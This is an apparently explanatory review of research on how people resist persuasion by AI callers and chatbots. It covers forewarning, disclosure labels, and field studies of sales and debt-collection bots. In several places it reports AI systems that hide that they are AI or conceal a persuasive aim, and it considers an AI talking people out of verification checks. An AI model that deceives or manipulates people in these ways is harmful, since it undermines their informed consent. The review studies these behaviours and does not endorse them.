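# Suspicion and slower decisions when the persuader is an AI

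## How people resist persuasion, and what it does to decision time

Psychologists and marketing researchers have spent decades studying how people respond to persuasion and why they so often resist it. Now that AI systems do part of the persuading, a newer question is whether people will decide faster or grow wary when an AI that argues better than any human needs their approval. The answer matters to a dispute over how quickly an advanced AI could act in a world where contracts, payments and building permits need a human's consent. This requirement will hardly slow the AI down if good arguments win consent quickly, but if they make people suspicious, approval may take longer as the AI becomes more persuasive.

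Suspicion can affect trust, compliance or decision time, and the three need not change together. Trust is what the person being persuaded thinks of the AI's honesty and competence. Compliance is doing what the AI asks, such as buying, paying or approving. Decision time runs from the first approach to a settled yes or no, including any checks and repeat attempts. Someone may distrust a caller but still buy to end the call, or trust a surgeon completely but take a month to decide on an operation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that people who had read a chatbot's persuasive instructions changed their opinions less but stayed in the conversation longer. The older experiments on resistance mostly recorded opinions, so any conclusions from them about decision time are inferences.

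### Persuasion and manipulation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by the language models behind chatbots, defines influence as any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person can in principle resist, which rules out coercion. It is rational when the persuader openly offers reasons and evidence for inspection, and manipulative when the persuader covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. People who change their minds for good reasons can explain those reasons afterwards and stand by the change. Some people who are manipulated never find out, and those who do feel used.

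In practice, honest advocacy and manipulation can be hard to tell apart. A salesman who quotes the true savings from solar panels but omits the cost of replacing a part after ten years has told no lie, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line for this kind of selective use of facts. During the conversation, skilled manipulation can sound exactly like honest advocacy, so people suspect both. An AI with a good case and nothing to hide may therefore still face defences that people developed against cheats.

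### The persuasion knowledge model

The standard account of how people resist persuasion comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. People use this "persuasion knowledge" in steps.

A dealer tells a woman looking at a used car that another buyer is coming at four. If she has never heard this line before, she takes it as a fact about demand for the car. If she has, she recognises a tactic and now takes the remark as a sign that the dealer wants her to hurry. Researchers call this step the "change of meaning". She then chooses a way of coping that suits her own goals. She might walk out, ask for another day, or buy on the spot because the price is fair and she needs a car by Monday. Coping therefore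 includes more than resistance. Friestad and Wright were interested in how consumers use a sales attempt to refine their view of the product and of the seller, and a consumer who recognises a tactic may still buy but respect the seller less.

Suspicion tends to spread. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, cite evidence that people generalise from one misleading advertisement to the belief that all advertising is untruthful. If people come to generalise about AI callers in the same way, one dishonest call will make the next less likely to succeed, even if it is honest. Some people are also more alert to manipulation than others to begin with, though the difference is easy to erase. *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, a study of how people judge brands, compared people who mainly want to avoid losses with people who mainly pursue gains. The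 two groups judged brands alike when the manipulative intent was obvious and when nothing pointed to it. When the researchers planted a suspicion of manipulation beforehand, the people pursuing gains reacted much like those avoiding losses.

The weak point in people's resistance to a persuader of superhuman skill is the first step, recognizing the tactic. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as a literacy in common marketing tactics, and Fransen and colleagues note that it grows with age and exposure to marketing. Exposure to human salespeople does not prepare anyone for a tactic that no human has used. Jones and Bergen think such tactics are possible because developers can reward a model directly for changing minds, and the model may then find arguments that work for reasons its developers can't understand.

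A listener who misses the tactic may still be suspicious of the source if she knows she is talking to an AI with a reputation for winning arguments. She can quickly dismiss the message because it comes from a machine that is trying to persuade her. Fransen and colleagues report that dismissing the source takes less effort than counterarguing (producing objections to a message while receiving it), because the listener has to process only a single cue.

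### Reactance and forewarning

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people value their freedom to choose, and that pressure on it arouses a drive to win it back, which he called reactance. The theory predicts that people will resist even good advice if they feel pressured to take it. Its best-known finding is the boomerang effect, in which an appeal backfires, as when a health campaign increases the unhealthy behaviour or an advertising campaign reduces sales. Later research, reviewed by Fransen and colleagues, found that anger and counterarguing are intertwined in reactance. If reactance dominates, people are likely to refuse quickly when an AI presses hard, because they can defend their freedom without thinking about the topic.

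Forewarning research studies how people respond when they know in advance that someone will try to persuade them. In *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, Petty and Cacioppo (1979) gave undergraduates a message about an issue that affected them either directly or only indirectly, and warned some of them that it was meant to persuade. The warned students agreed less and counterargued more, especially when the issue affected them directly. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, estimated that the warning reduced agreement by 1.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) among the directly affected students. Among the others, the reduction was 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

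In two 1977 experiments by the same psychologists, students learned what a speaker was going to argue, wrote down their thoughts, and then received the appeal. The attempt to persuade them backfired: they ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither warning nor appeal.

Across the 17 comparisons that Wood and Quinn pooled, people who were warned before an appeal agreed with it less than people who heard it without a warning, by 0.38 standard deviations on average. The warning rarely cancelled the appeal's effect completely. In seven studies that allowed the comparison, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who had heard no appeal.

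Resistance also seems to require time to think. When experimenters kept people busy with another task between the warning and the appeal, the warning stopped working. In three experiments on topics the audience cared about, a pause of two to ten minutes before the appeal made resistance stronger. Extra time did not reliably help people who had no motive to use it. Because the experimenters set the pause, these studies don't show whether suspicious people would take extra time on their own.

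Wood and Quinn's results also count against reactance as the main explanation. If people resisted mainly because they felt their freedom was threatened, announcing an intent to persuade should provoke more resistance than merely naming the speaker's topic and position. But the two kinds of warning lowered agreement by similar amounts, 0.45 and 0.42. Reactance may still play some part, since one experiment from 1986 found that warned people worried more about someone manipulating their opinions. Overall, the pooled evidence fits people pausing to build counterarguments better than people reacting against a threat to their freedom, which would make slow resistance at least as likely as a quick refusal.

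However, when researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the appeal, people had already moved towards the speaker's position by 0.37 standard deviations. They moved by 0.71 when the warning described the speaker as an expert, and not at all when it described an ordinary peer. When they were told that earlier audiences had found the message convincing, they moved by 0.88. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people don't like to feel gullible, so someone who expects to be persuaded can save face by agreeing early.

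An AI's reputation for persuading people would serve as a warning that an appeal is coming. Warned people sometimes move toward the speaker's position before hearing the appeal, so a more persuasive AI might get faster consent. This early agreement is weak, however. It disappeared when experimenters cancelled the appeal, and once the appeal arrived, the speaker's reputation made no difference to how much warned people resisted. When the topic had immediate consequences for them, people moved away from the speaker's position before hearing the appeal. Studies with expert speakers also tended to announce a persuasive message and use factual topics, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from expertise. Early agreement looks most plausible for decisions that people care little about, which are seldom the ones where it is worth waiting for their approval.

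### Epistemic vigilance

Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to error and deceit. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication remains worthwhile because people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. If so, people should still believe most of what they hear, but check harder when the speaker has a motive to mislead or the claim fits poorly with what they know.

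Children develop vigilance towards deception early and in stages. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds prefer the word of a kind informant to that of a mean one. Children understand that what a known liar tells them is false only at about four, and they keep getting better at spotting lies from someone who means to deceive them through their fifth and sixth years. Judging whether a speaker means well thus comes before judging what the speaker says, and adults who cannot follow an AI's argument may also start by judging the speaker's intentions.

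Vigilance also affects speakers. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends the view, against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, that people tell the truth largely because their listeners would catch them lying. This may constrain an AI less. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model does not face the social and reputational consequences that deter people from lying, though the company running it may. Listeners who cannot rely on those consequences have reason to look for some other assurance of honesty, and those who know that the speaker can make a bad case sound good may reasonably give a good-sounding case less weight.

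### Four responses to suspicion

Suppose an AI phones Ruth on behalf of an electricity supplier. It tells her that it is an AI and offers her a cheaper contract if she switches tonight. If she weren't suspicious, she would need about five minutes to decide.

A suspicious person may refuse at once, for example by hanging up after twenty seconds, having considered only who was calling. Some people avoid the persuader altogether. Fransen and colleagues describe shoppers who cross the street to avoid a salesperson, and people can avoid a caller by letting the phone ring. If the refusal is final, suspicion has shortened the decision.

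A person or institution that suspects manipulation may take longer to decide, which is called defensive slowing. For example, a customer might ask about exit fees, look for the catch and say she needs to think about it. She may take several more days to decide, and she may still say yes.

A person may take a verification step, a check made outside the conversation before she acts. For example, she might find the supplier's number on an old bill, ring it the next morning and wait in a queue. The time this takes doesn't depend on how good the argument was. An AI that argues better can shorten the wait only by talking her out of the check, which a wary person will take as a bad sign.

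Suspicion may also have no effect on a person's answer or on how long they take to decide. Ruth may well distrust the voice, but she assumes that every caller wants a sale, this one included, and she deals with the offer in five minutes, as she would have anyway.

A quick refusal on the phone is hard to score because it often isn't final. Suppose the supplier calls reluctant households again every two weeks, and each call has a one in four chance of getting a yes. On average, it then takes four calls over six weeks to get Ruth's agreement. In general, if p is the chance of a yes on each call and g is the gap between calls, the average wait is g(1 − p)/p. Ruth would have agreed much sooner if she had spent five days thinking suspiciously about the offer and then said yes.

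The sum assumes that earlier calls don't affect later ones, which is doubtful. Ruth may remember her objections, and repeated calls give her new reasons to feel pushed, so p may fall. But p may also rise, since some research that Jones and Bergen cite suggests that people find an argument more believable just because they have heard it before.

Refusals slow the AI down more if it needs Ruth in particular. A supplier that wants a thousand new customers loses twenty seconds when she refuses, then calls someone else. Automated calls are so cheap that it can keep calling despite many refusals. But if Ruth owns the one strip of land that a power line has to cross, the AI can't go to someone else instead.

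## AI callers in sales and debt collection

A loan company in Asia has run a real test close to Ruth's invented electricity call. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 of the company's customers got a sales call from either a human or a voice bot. The bot followed a tight script and predates the language models behind today's chatbots, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They still matter because whether and when customers learned during the call that they were talking to a machine was randomized.

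### A sales bot that announced itself

The calls went to borrowers with good credit who had paid 11 of their 12 monthly instalments, according to *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis's summary of the experiment on a marketing blog. Each caller offered to renew the loan on special terms that expired after 24 hours. The company had trained the bot on recordings from its own call centre, and 97% of customers did not notice it was a machine.

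One group of customers spoke to staff from the bottom fifth of the company's sales ranking, and another to staff from the top fifth. The other four groups spoke to the bot. It told one group at the start that it was a machine, another after the sales talk, and a third only after the customer had decided, and it never told the fourth.

The bot that didn't disclose it was an AI sold as well as the proficient staff and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Later disclosure reduced sales less. Customers who were told after deciding bought almost as often as those who spoke to the best staff. Customers who were told after the sales talk but before deciding bought less often than that. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a piece of student coursework on the experiment, reports that they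 still bought significantly more often than those who were told at the start. Since the offer and the voice were the same, early disclosure seems to have done much of its damage by stopping people from listening.

Luo and colleagues found that early disclosure made calls substantially shorter. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure. If that is right, the 44% or so who stayed on the line bought less than half as often as customers who didn't know the caller was an AI (0.203 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.46), even though those who stayed were presumably the more willing ones. Hang-ups would then explain only part of the lost sales, which fits what Luo and colleagues found when they corrected for hang-ups and still saw a drop. The 56% needs some caution, because Sisodiya reports no significant difference in hang-up rates between the groups. Sisodiya also describes a steep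 loss of customers in the first seconds after early disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

According to Luo and colleagues, customers left because they thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, so they were curt with it and bought less. They were wrong about its competence, since the same bot matched the best staff when customers didn't know it was a bot. In *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), a press release from Temple University's Fox School of Business, Luo added that people had no problem being rude once they knew they were talking to a robot. Customers who had used AI before minded the disclosure less.

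In this experiment, disclosure lowered trust and compliance but shortened decision time, because customers refused sooner rather than taking longer to weigh or check the offer. They had little chance to delay. The researchers recorded a response that came within about a minute, and the offer lapsed after a day, so a customer who wanted a week to think had to refuse.

The reason for the refusals also limits how far the result applies to a superhuman persuader. These customers dismissed the bot because they underestimated it, and nothing in the explanation suggests that they feared its skill. An AI with a public record of winning arguments would probably not seem ignorant, so this handicap should shrink as AI improves. Because bots had a reputation for clumsiness in 2019, the result can't show whether suspicion would take its place.

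A 79.7% drop means that the company has to call about five times as many customers to make the same number of sales, at almost no extra cost per call, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a release from the journal's publisher. For a caller who needs one particular person, as with Ruth's strip of land, the drop means a longer wait. If an undisclosed bot calls every two weeks and has a one in five chance of a yes each time, it gets a yes eight weeks after the first call, on average. If disclosure cuts that chance by 79.7%, the average wait grows to about 47 weeks, provided that every later call has the same chance as the first.

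Disclosing that the caller is an AI has reduced responses much less in other cold calls. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a bot call 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to offer them loads. When the bot said at the start that it was a bot, the chance that a driver responded fell by about 11 percentage points. The paper's appendix shows no detectable effect on call length or on the driver's intention to take the load. When the disclosed bot also used interjections and filler words such as "um", drivers responded about as often as they did to the plain, undisclosed bot, and their intention to accept was 15 points higher.

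The drivers had joined the platform to find loads, and saying yes committed them to little, because someone would discuss the price with them later. The disclosure was also easy to miss. In a sample call, the bot introduces itself as the platform's AI customer service and, one line later, as its dispatcher. This is another scripted bot, and the calls date from 2022 or earlier, although the study was published later.

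### Debt collection by a recognisable machine

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that had used AI callers alongside human debt collectors since 2018, using records from April 2021 to December 2023. The AI sorted each spoken answer into one of seven categories and chose its reply based on the category. It usually asked for payment within two hours, settled for the end of the day if the borrower wanted longer, and warned of late fees and a worse credit record.

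The AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognise as non-human, so most borrowers presumably knew a machine was calling. But the lender did not vary whether borrowers could tell, so the gap between AI and human callers combines the effect of knowing the caller is a machine with the effect of the caller being worse at the job.

Each month the lender picked a random tenth of its larger newly overdue debts, and the researchers looked at borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Humans made all the calls to half of them. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over. By day five, the borrowers called by the AI had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, about a quarter less than the others. The gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the rest of the year.

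A rule about small debts allowed a second comparison. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI permanently, while humans took over larger ones by day six. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below the cutoff with debts just above it and found that the AI was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. Borrowers with poor credit accounted for more of the lasting shortfall. Those with good credit may have needed only a reminder, which the AI can give.

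According to the phone records, borrowers' first conversations with the AI on the first day of calling lasted 28 seconds on average. Conversations with humans lasted 19 seconds longer, or 31 seconds longer after the researchers adjusted for the time of day. The AI's conversations were shorter even though borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human within ten seconds as on the AI. In the loan-renewal calls, by contrast, many customers reportedly hung up as soon as they heard the word "machine".

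Both AI and human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. About 44% of borrowers made that promise to the AI, 21 percentage points fewer than made it to a human. Borrowers also broke more of their promises to the AI. By the end of the same day, those who had promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the AI, even though a promise to a human could have a deadline as late as the end of the next day. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel no moral duty to a machine, or may find it less unpleasant to let one down.

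Because borrowers break these promises, the time they take to agree can be a misleading measure of decision time. A borrower who says "yes, today" to a machine after 25 seconds seems to have decided quickly, but if she doesn't pay, she has only ended the call. A developer whose AI collects quick verbal agreements from landowners or suppliers could also mistake them for decisions, and would find out when they didn't sign.

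Borrowers took longer to pay when the AI called. More than nine tenths of the gap in repayments at day five had closed by day 30, so most of the missing money was only late. The borrowers took longer to decide, but there is no sign that they used the time to deliberate or to check the caller's claims. They seem to have felt less pressure to act, and a borrower can put off an AI caller without being suspicious of it.

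Some of the damage lasted. Borrowers who had spent four days with the AI were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the one due a year later. Repayments also began lower when the first human call fell on a weekend or came from an inexperienced collector, but that difference faded within days. Choi and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because even their weakest human callers did much better than the AI. A human as bad as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

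The researchers also tested whether differences in calling practices explained why the AI collected less. Human collectors called each borrower 29% more often on the first day, but the longer gaps between the AI's calls accounted for only about 1.7 points of that day's 8.8-point shortfall. Humans were also quicker to call the borrower's parents or colleagues. From April 2022, the lender stopped all such calls before day five, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less than the humans through day four.

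The AI's skill also affected how soon borrowers paid. After an improvement in the autumn of 2021, the AI collected 3 points more by day five. That left harder cases for the human collectors who took over on day six, so they collected 3 points less and the total was about the same.

In the field experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI debt collectors that did not disclose they were AI outperformed humans by 49% to 94% when they were friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When they used the wrong emotion, they did worse than humans. The software and its instructions also differed from those in Choi and colleagues' study, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from hiding that the caller was an AI.

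AI callers are also getting harder to recognise by voice. In May 2026 the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, described a cold call to a Brisbane radio host from "Daniel", an AI property assistant that did not disclose that it was an AI. She talked to it for several minutes before she realised (*AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency*, 2026). As these voices improve, people will depend more on disclosure to know that an AI is calling, unless they begin to suspect every unfamiliar caller.

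Evidence on how people treat callers built on language models is still thin. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered an experiment in which such a caller would ring 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was making the call, for example that it could offer earlier appointments. The planned measures include bookings, call length and, if the data allow, the share of calls that fail within a minute. That last measure would show whether giving a reason for the AI's involvement keeps people on the line. The registration gives no results.

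### Advertisements that named ChatGPT as the writer

Disclosure has also helped sellers. For *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng placed shampoo advertisements on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Employees wrote some of the texts, ChatGPT wrote others, and employees working with ChatGPT wrote the rest. Some posts began with a line saying that ChatGPT had written the text, alone or with humans. Each post appeared on users' screens about 48,000 times.

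Without labels, the three kinds of text did equally well. Naming ChatGPT as the sole writer increased responses by 48.1% compared with the same text unlabelled, and naming humans and ChatGPT together increased them by 30.6%. Responses included every click, comment, like and share, and were rare to begin with, at about one for every 400 views.

Curiosity seems to explain most of the gain. Weibo shows only the first lines of a post, and the label led more people to click to read the rest but had no comparable effect on likes. ChatGPT was then only months old, so a label naming it was a novelty, and He and colleagues expect the extra attention to fade. The experiment also had fewer labelled posts than planned, because Weibo banned such labels a few days after it began.

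A survey of 1,055 people mostly removed the effect of curiosity by paying them to read and rate the texts in full. Labels still raised the scores slightly, by 3.0% for ChatGPT alone and 5.3% for humans with ChatGPT. But labelling a text as human-written also raised its score, by 4.2%, so people may have been responding partly to the labelling itself. Respondents who saw labels took about as long over the questionnaire as those who did not. This is one of the few direct measures of time in such work, though the respondents had no money of their own at stake.

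He and colleagues suggest that people may react better to language models than to older bots because the newer systems are more human-like. That may be part of the explanation, but the shampoo advertisement and the loan call differ in more than the age of the technology. A reader can ignore a post without keeping anyone waiting, and clicking on it commits her to nothing, whereas the loan customer had to respond at once to a stranger's voice asking for a financial commitment. The AI label also told the reader less about whom she was dealing with, because a company was still selling the shampoo even though ChatGPT had written the words. She had no need to ask whether the writer understood her situation. Written political messages are closer to the advertisements in these respects, and there too AI labels often leave people's attitudes unchanged.

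### When customers choose to talk

Like a cold caller, an AI sales agent in an online shop tries to make a sale through live conversation, but the customer chooses whether to talk to it. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent built on a language model, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The chat window greeted visitors with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo later bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

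Those numbers come from the company that sells the agent, and they exclude anyone who ignored the chat window because they dislike talking to machines, much as some people refuse to start a political conversation with an AI. On the phone, the same person would answer, hear the disclosure and hang up, and the experiment would count the call as a lost sale. The AI label could therefore put many people off even if success rates are equal among those who chose to chat.

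Another comparison in the trial is more relevant to what happens as persuaders improve. Tannenbaum gave some visitors a chat run by GPT-5.2, a leading general-purpose model, with the same label, tools and instructions as Javo, which the company had trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Among visitors who chatted, Javo achieved 21.6% more conversions than GPT-5.2, and returns and complaints stayed within limits the company had set beforehand. If the result holds up outside the vendor's own trial, people who knowingly choose to talk to an AI buy more from one that is better at selling. The purchases were mostly ordinary ones, such as cosmetics, furniture and hotel rooms, on sites the visitors had come to by themselves.

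Job applicants also have a reason to stay on the line, because they want the job and would lose more than the caller by hanging up. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. Landowners or suppliers might likewise be more patient with an AI seeking a signature or contract if they also wanted the deal. If they did not, they might respond more like the people who received the loan calls.

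## Telling people what a chatbot is, and what it wants

Identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure tells them that the AI is trying to persuade them, of what, and how. In the 2019 loan calls, most sales disappeared when the bot said at the start that it was a machine. Chatbots that argue about public policy seem to lose almost none of their influence when people are told that they are talking to an AI, but about half of it when people also learn what the chatbot is trying to make them believe.

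### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure in one experiment in late July 2026. Each of 1,500 UK adults chatted with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues and rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, with instructions to rely on facts, studies and expert opinion and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade.

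About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which they could not click past for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the information throughout the chat. The rest saw the same badge on a longer card that named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and warned that the chatbot was not supposed to admit what it was doing. The server that ran the chatbot had no record of who had seen which notice, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

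Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label. Among those who also saw the chatbot's intent and instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that a label makes none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they set 3.7 points as the limit for a difference too small to matter. They then tested whether the label weakened persuasion by at least that much, and whether it strengthened it by at least that much, and the data ruled out both. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the issue they discussed, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The 3.7-point limit was generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's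 effect without a label, but the confidence interval is narrower and extends to about a sixth of that effect at most.

The label probably had so little effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Among those who had seen no notice, 29.5% mistakenly remembered a label.

### What people did with the chatbot's instructions

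People who read the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than people who saw only the label. The scale measured how much people noticed the chatbot trying to influence them and recognised its strategies. The readers of the instructions also rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative and reported 0.49 points more counterarguing. Anger did not rise significantly and averaged below 2 out of 7 in every group, so their response looks more like the calmer resistance in the older forewarning studies than like reactance.

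The transcripts are consistent with this. Among people who had read the instructions, 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, about twice the share in the other two groups. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't show that arguing back protected people. They asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, and someone whose opinion hasn't changed may remember having argued more.

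An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 checkable claims as accurate, so the people who resisted were largely resisting true statements. But the longer notice also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, and some people may have reacted more to the concealment than to the purpose. The experiment tested the notice as a whole, so it can't separate the two effects. An AI that stated its aim from the start might lose less of its persuasive effect.

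People who read the instructions also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable. They were more willing to see the campaign penalised, for instance by agreeing that such organisations should be held publicly accountable. Each difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label alone did not measurably harm the campaign's standing. A developer who needs many consents might worry more about losing goodwill than about losing one argument, because a landowner who thinks badly of the developer may be harder to deal with next time.

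It is less clear that disclosing intent would matter when an AI is trying to get someone to sign a contract. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research that found disclosure adds little when the persuasive intent is already obvious. Ruth doesn't need a notice to know that an AI calling on behalf of an electricity supplier is trying to get her to switch. People chatting about tax policy had less reason to assume that the chatbot was promoting a position, even when it spoke for a campaign. A sales AI's instructions could still surprise Ruth, for example if they included a rule against mentioning exit fees.

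The researchers also tested only one chatbot, so they couldn't measure how the protection changes as chatbots become more persuasive. If reading the instructions always halves an AI's influence, an AI twice as persuasive would move informed people as far as this one moved people who saw no notice.

### Did knowing the intent slow anyone down?

Participants had to write two messages and could write up to six. Those who had read the instructions wrote 3.4 on average, compared with 3.0 among people who saw no notice. They also spent more time in the conversation, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't report how much more.

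The gap between 3.0 and 3.4 messages is one of the few signs in the chatbot experiments that suspicion makes people take longer, and it is weak evidence. The number of chatbot messages in each group implies that people who saw only the AI label wrote about 3.2 messages, so more than half of the gap appeared without any mention of intent. Participants also had no real decision to make. They moved a slider on a policy they had no power over, and the survey moved on when they clicked "continue". Someone who writes an extra message to argue with a chatbot hasn't delayed a purchase or a permit, and she may have made up her mind before she started typing.

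Participants were also being paid to finish the survey, and only 15 of the 1,025 who reached a disclosure card quit before the chat began. Customers who answer a phone call aren't paid to stay on the line. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave early, which their design could not detect. The same notice could therefore lengthen conversations in a survey but shorten them outside it.

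People also argued more after a warning about political bias. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. All of them knew they were talking to ChatGPT, but some first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also mentioned political donations by Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

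The strongest warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 22% of those who read this warning gave the belief up completely, compared with 34% of those who read no warning. A milder warning about partisan bias worked nearly as well, and both reduced persuasion significantly more than a general caution that AI systems can be biased. As with the campaign chatbot, people responded more to which side the AI seemed to favor than to the fact that it was an AI.

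People who read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they became more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that some people might use the warning as an excuse to stop paying attention. Every conversation lasted three rounds, so people couldn't end it early or extend it. Writing a longer objection takes more effort, and presumably more time, but here too nobody was waiting for an answer.

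### Labels that told people something new

If labels fail only because people already know they are talking to an AI, they should work when people don't know. Written messages can test this, because readers often can't tell who wrote them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

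Among people who weren't told who wrote the text, only 31% thought an AI had, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and nearly all of them believed it, but it made almost no difference to how far the messages shifted opinions. The average shift was 9.7 points, and the estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). People also found the labelled message about as accurate as the unlabelled one and were about as willing to share it.

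Readers moved about one point less when the label named an AI instead of a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Older readers were an exception, moving about three points less. The label may have helped the AI by calling it an "expert" trained in US policy. A plainer or more sceptical label might have made the AI less persuasive.

Studies of conversations have given mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and a chatbot then argued against it. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others were told it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups. In comments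 afterwards, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI, but leaving out those who suspected one didn't change the result.

However, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference when the conspiracy theories were about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human, whom the researchers presented as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People saw the AI as less neutral and felt it put more pressure on their freedom to choose. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine less biased and be less afraid of losing face in front of it.

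Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Either explanation would put an AI at a disadvantage when it asks for something important. But part of the gap may come from how they chose their sample. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but did not exclude suspicious people from the AI group. The excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but may well have been more distrustful in ways the survey didn't measure.

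The experiment also compared admitting to being an AI with pretending to be human, whereas most labelling studies compare a label with no label. Not disclosing that it is an AI gives a chatbot no advantage if people recognise it anyway, but may help it considerably if it can pass for a human, at least on subjects where people dislike taking advice from a machine.

### How trust can fall while persuasion holds

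A label can make people think less of an AI without making its arguments less effective. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent once they learned it was an AI, but thought the advice was just as good and were just as willing to use it. In experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people also trust someone less when that person discloses having used AI. Someone might think less of a colleague for having ChatGPT write her memo and still find the memo convincing.

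This is possible because a reader can judge an argument without trusting whoever made it. Suppose an AI-written message in favour of paying college athletes explains how much money universities earn from their games. A reader who dislikes AI can still follow the reasoning and decide whether it makes sense. Gallegos and colleagues used messages like this, full of evidence and with the factual errors corrected, and they think this may partly explain their results. They expect labels to matter more if AI persuaders turn to personal or emotional appeals.

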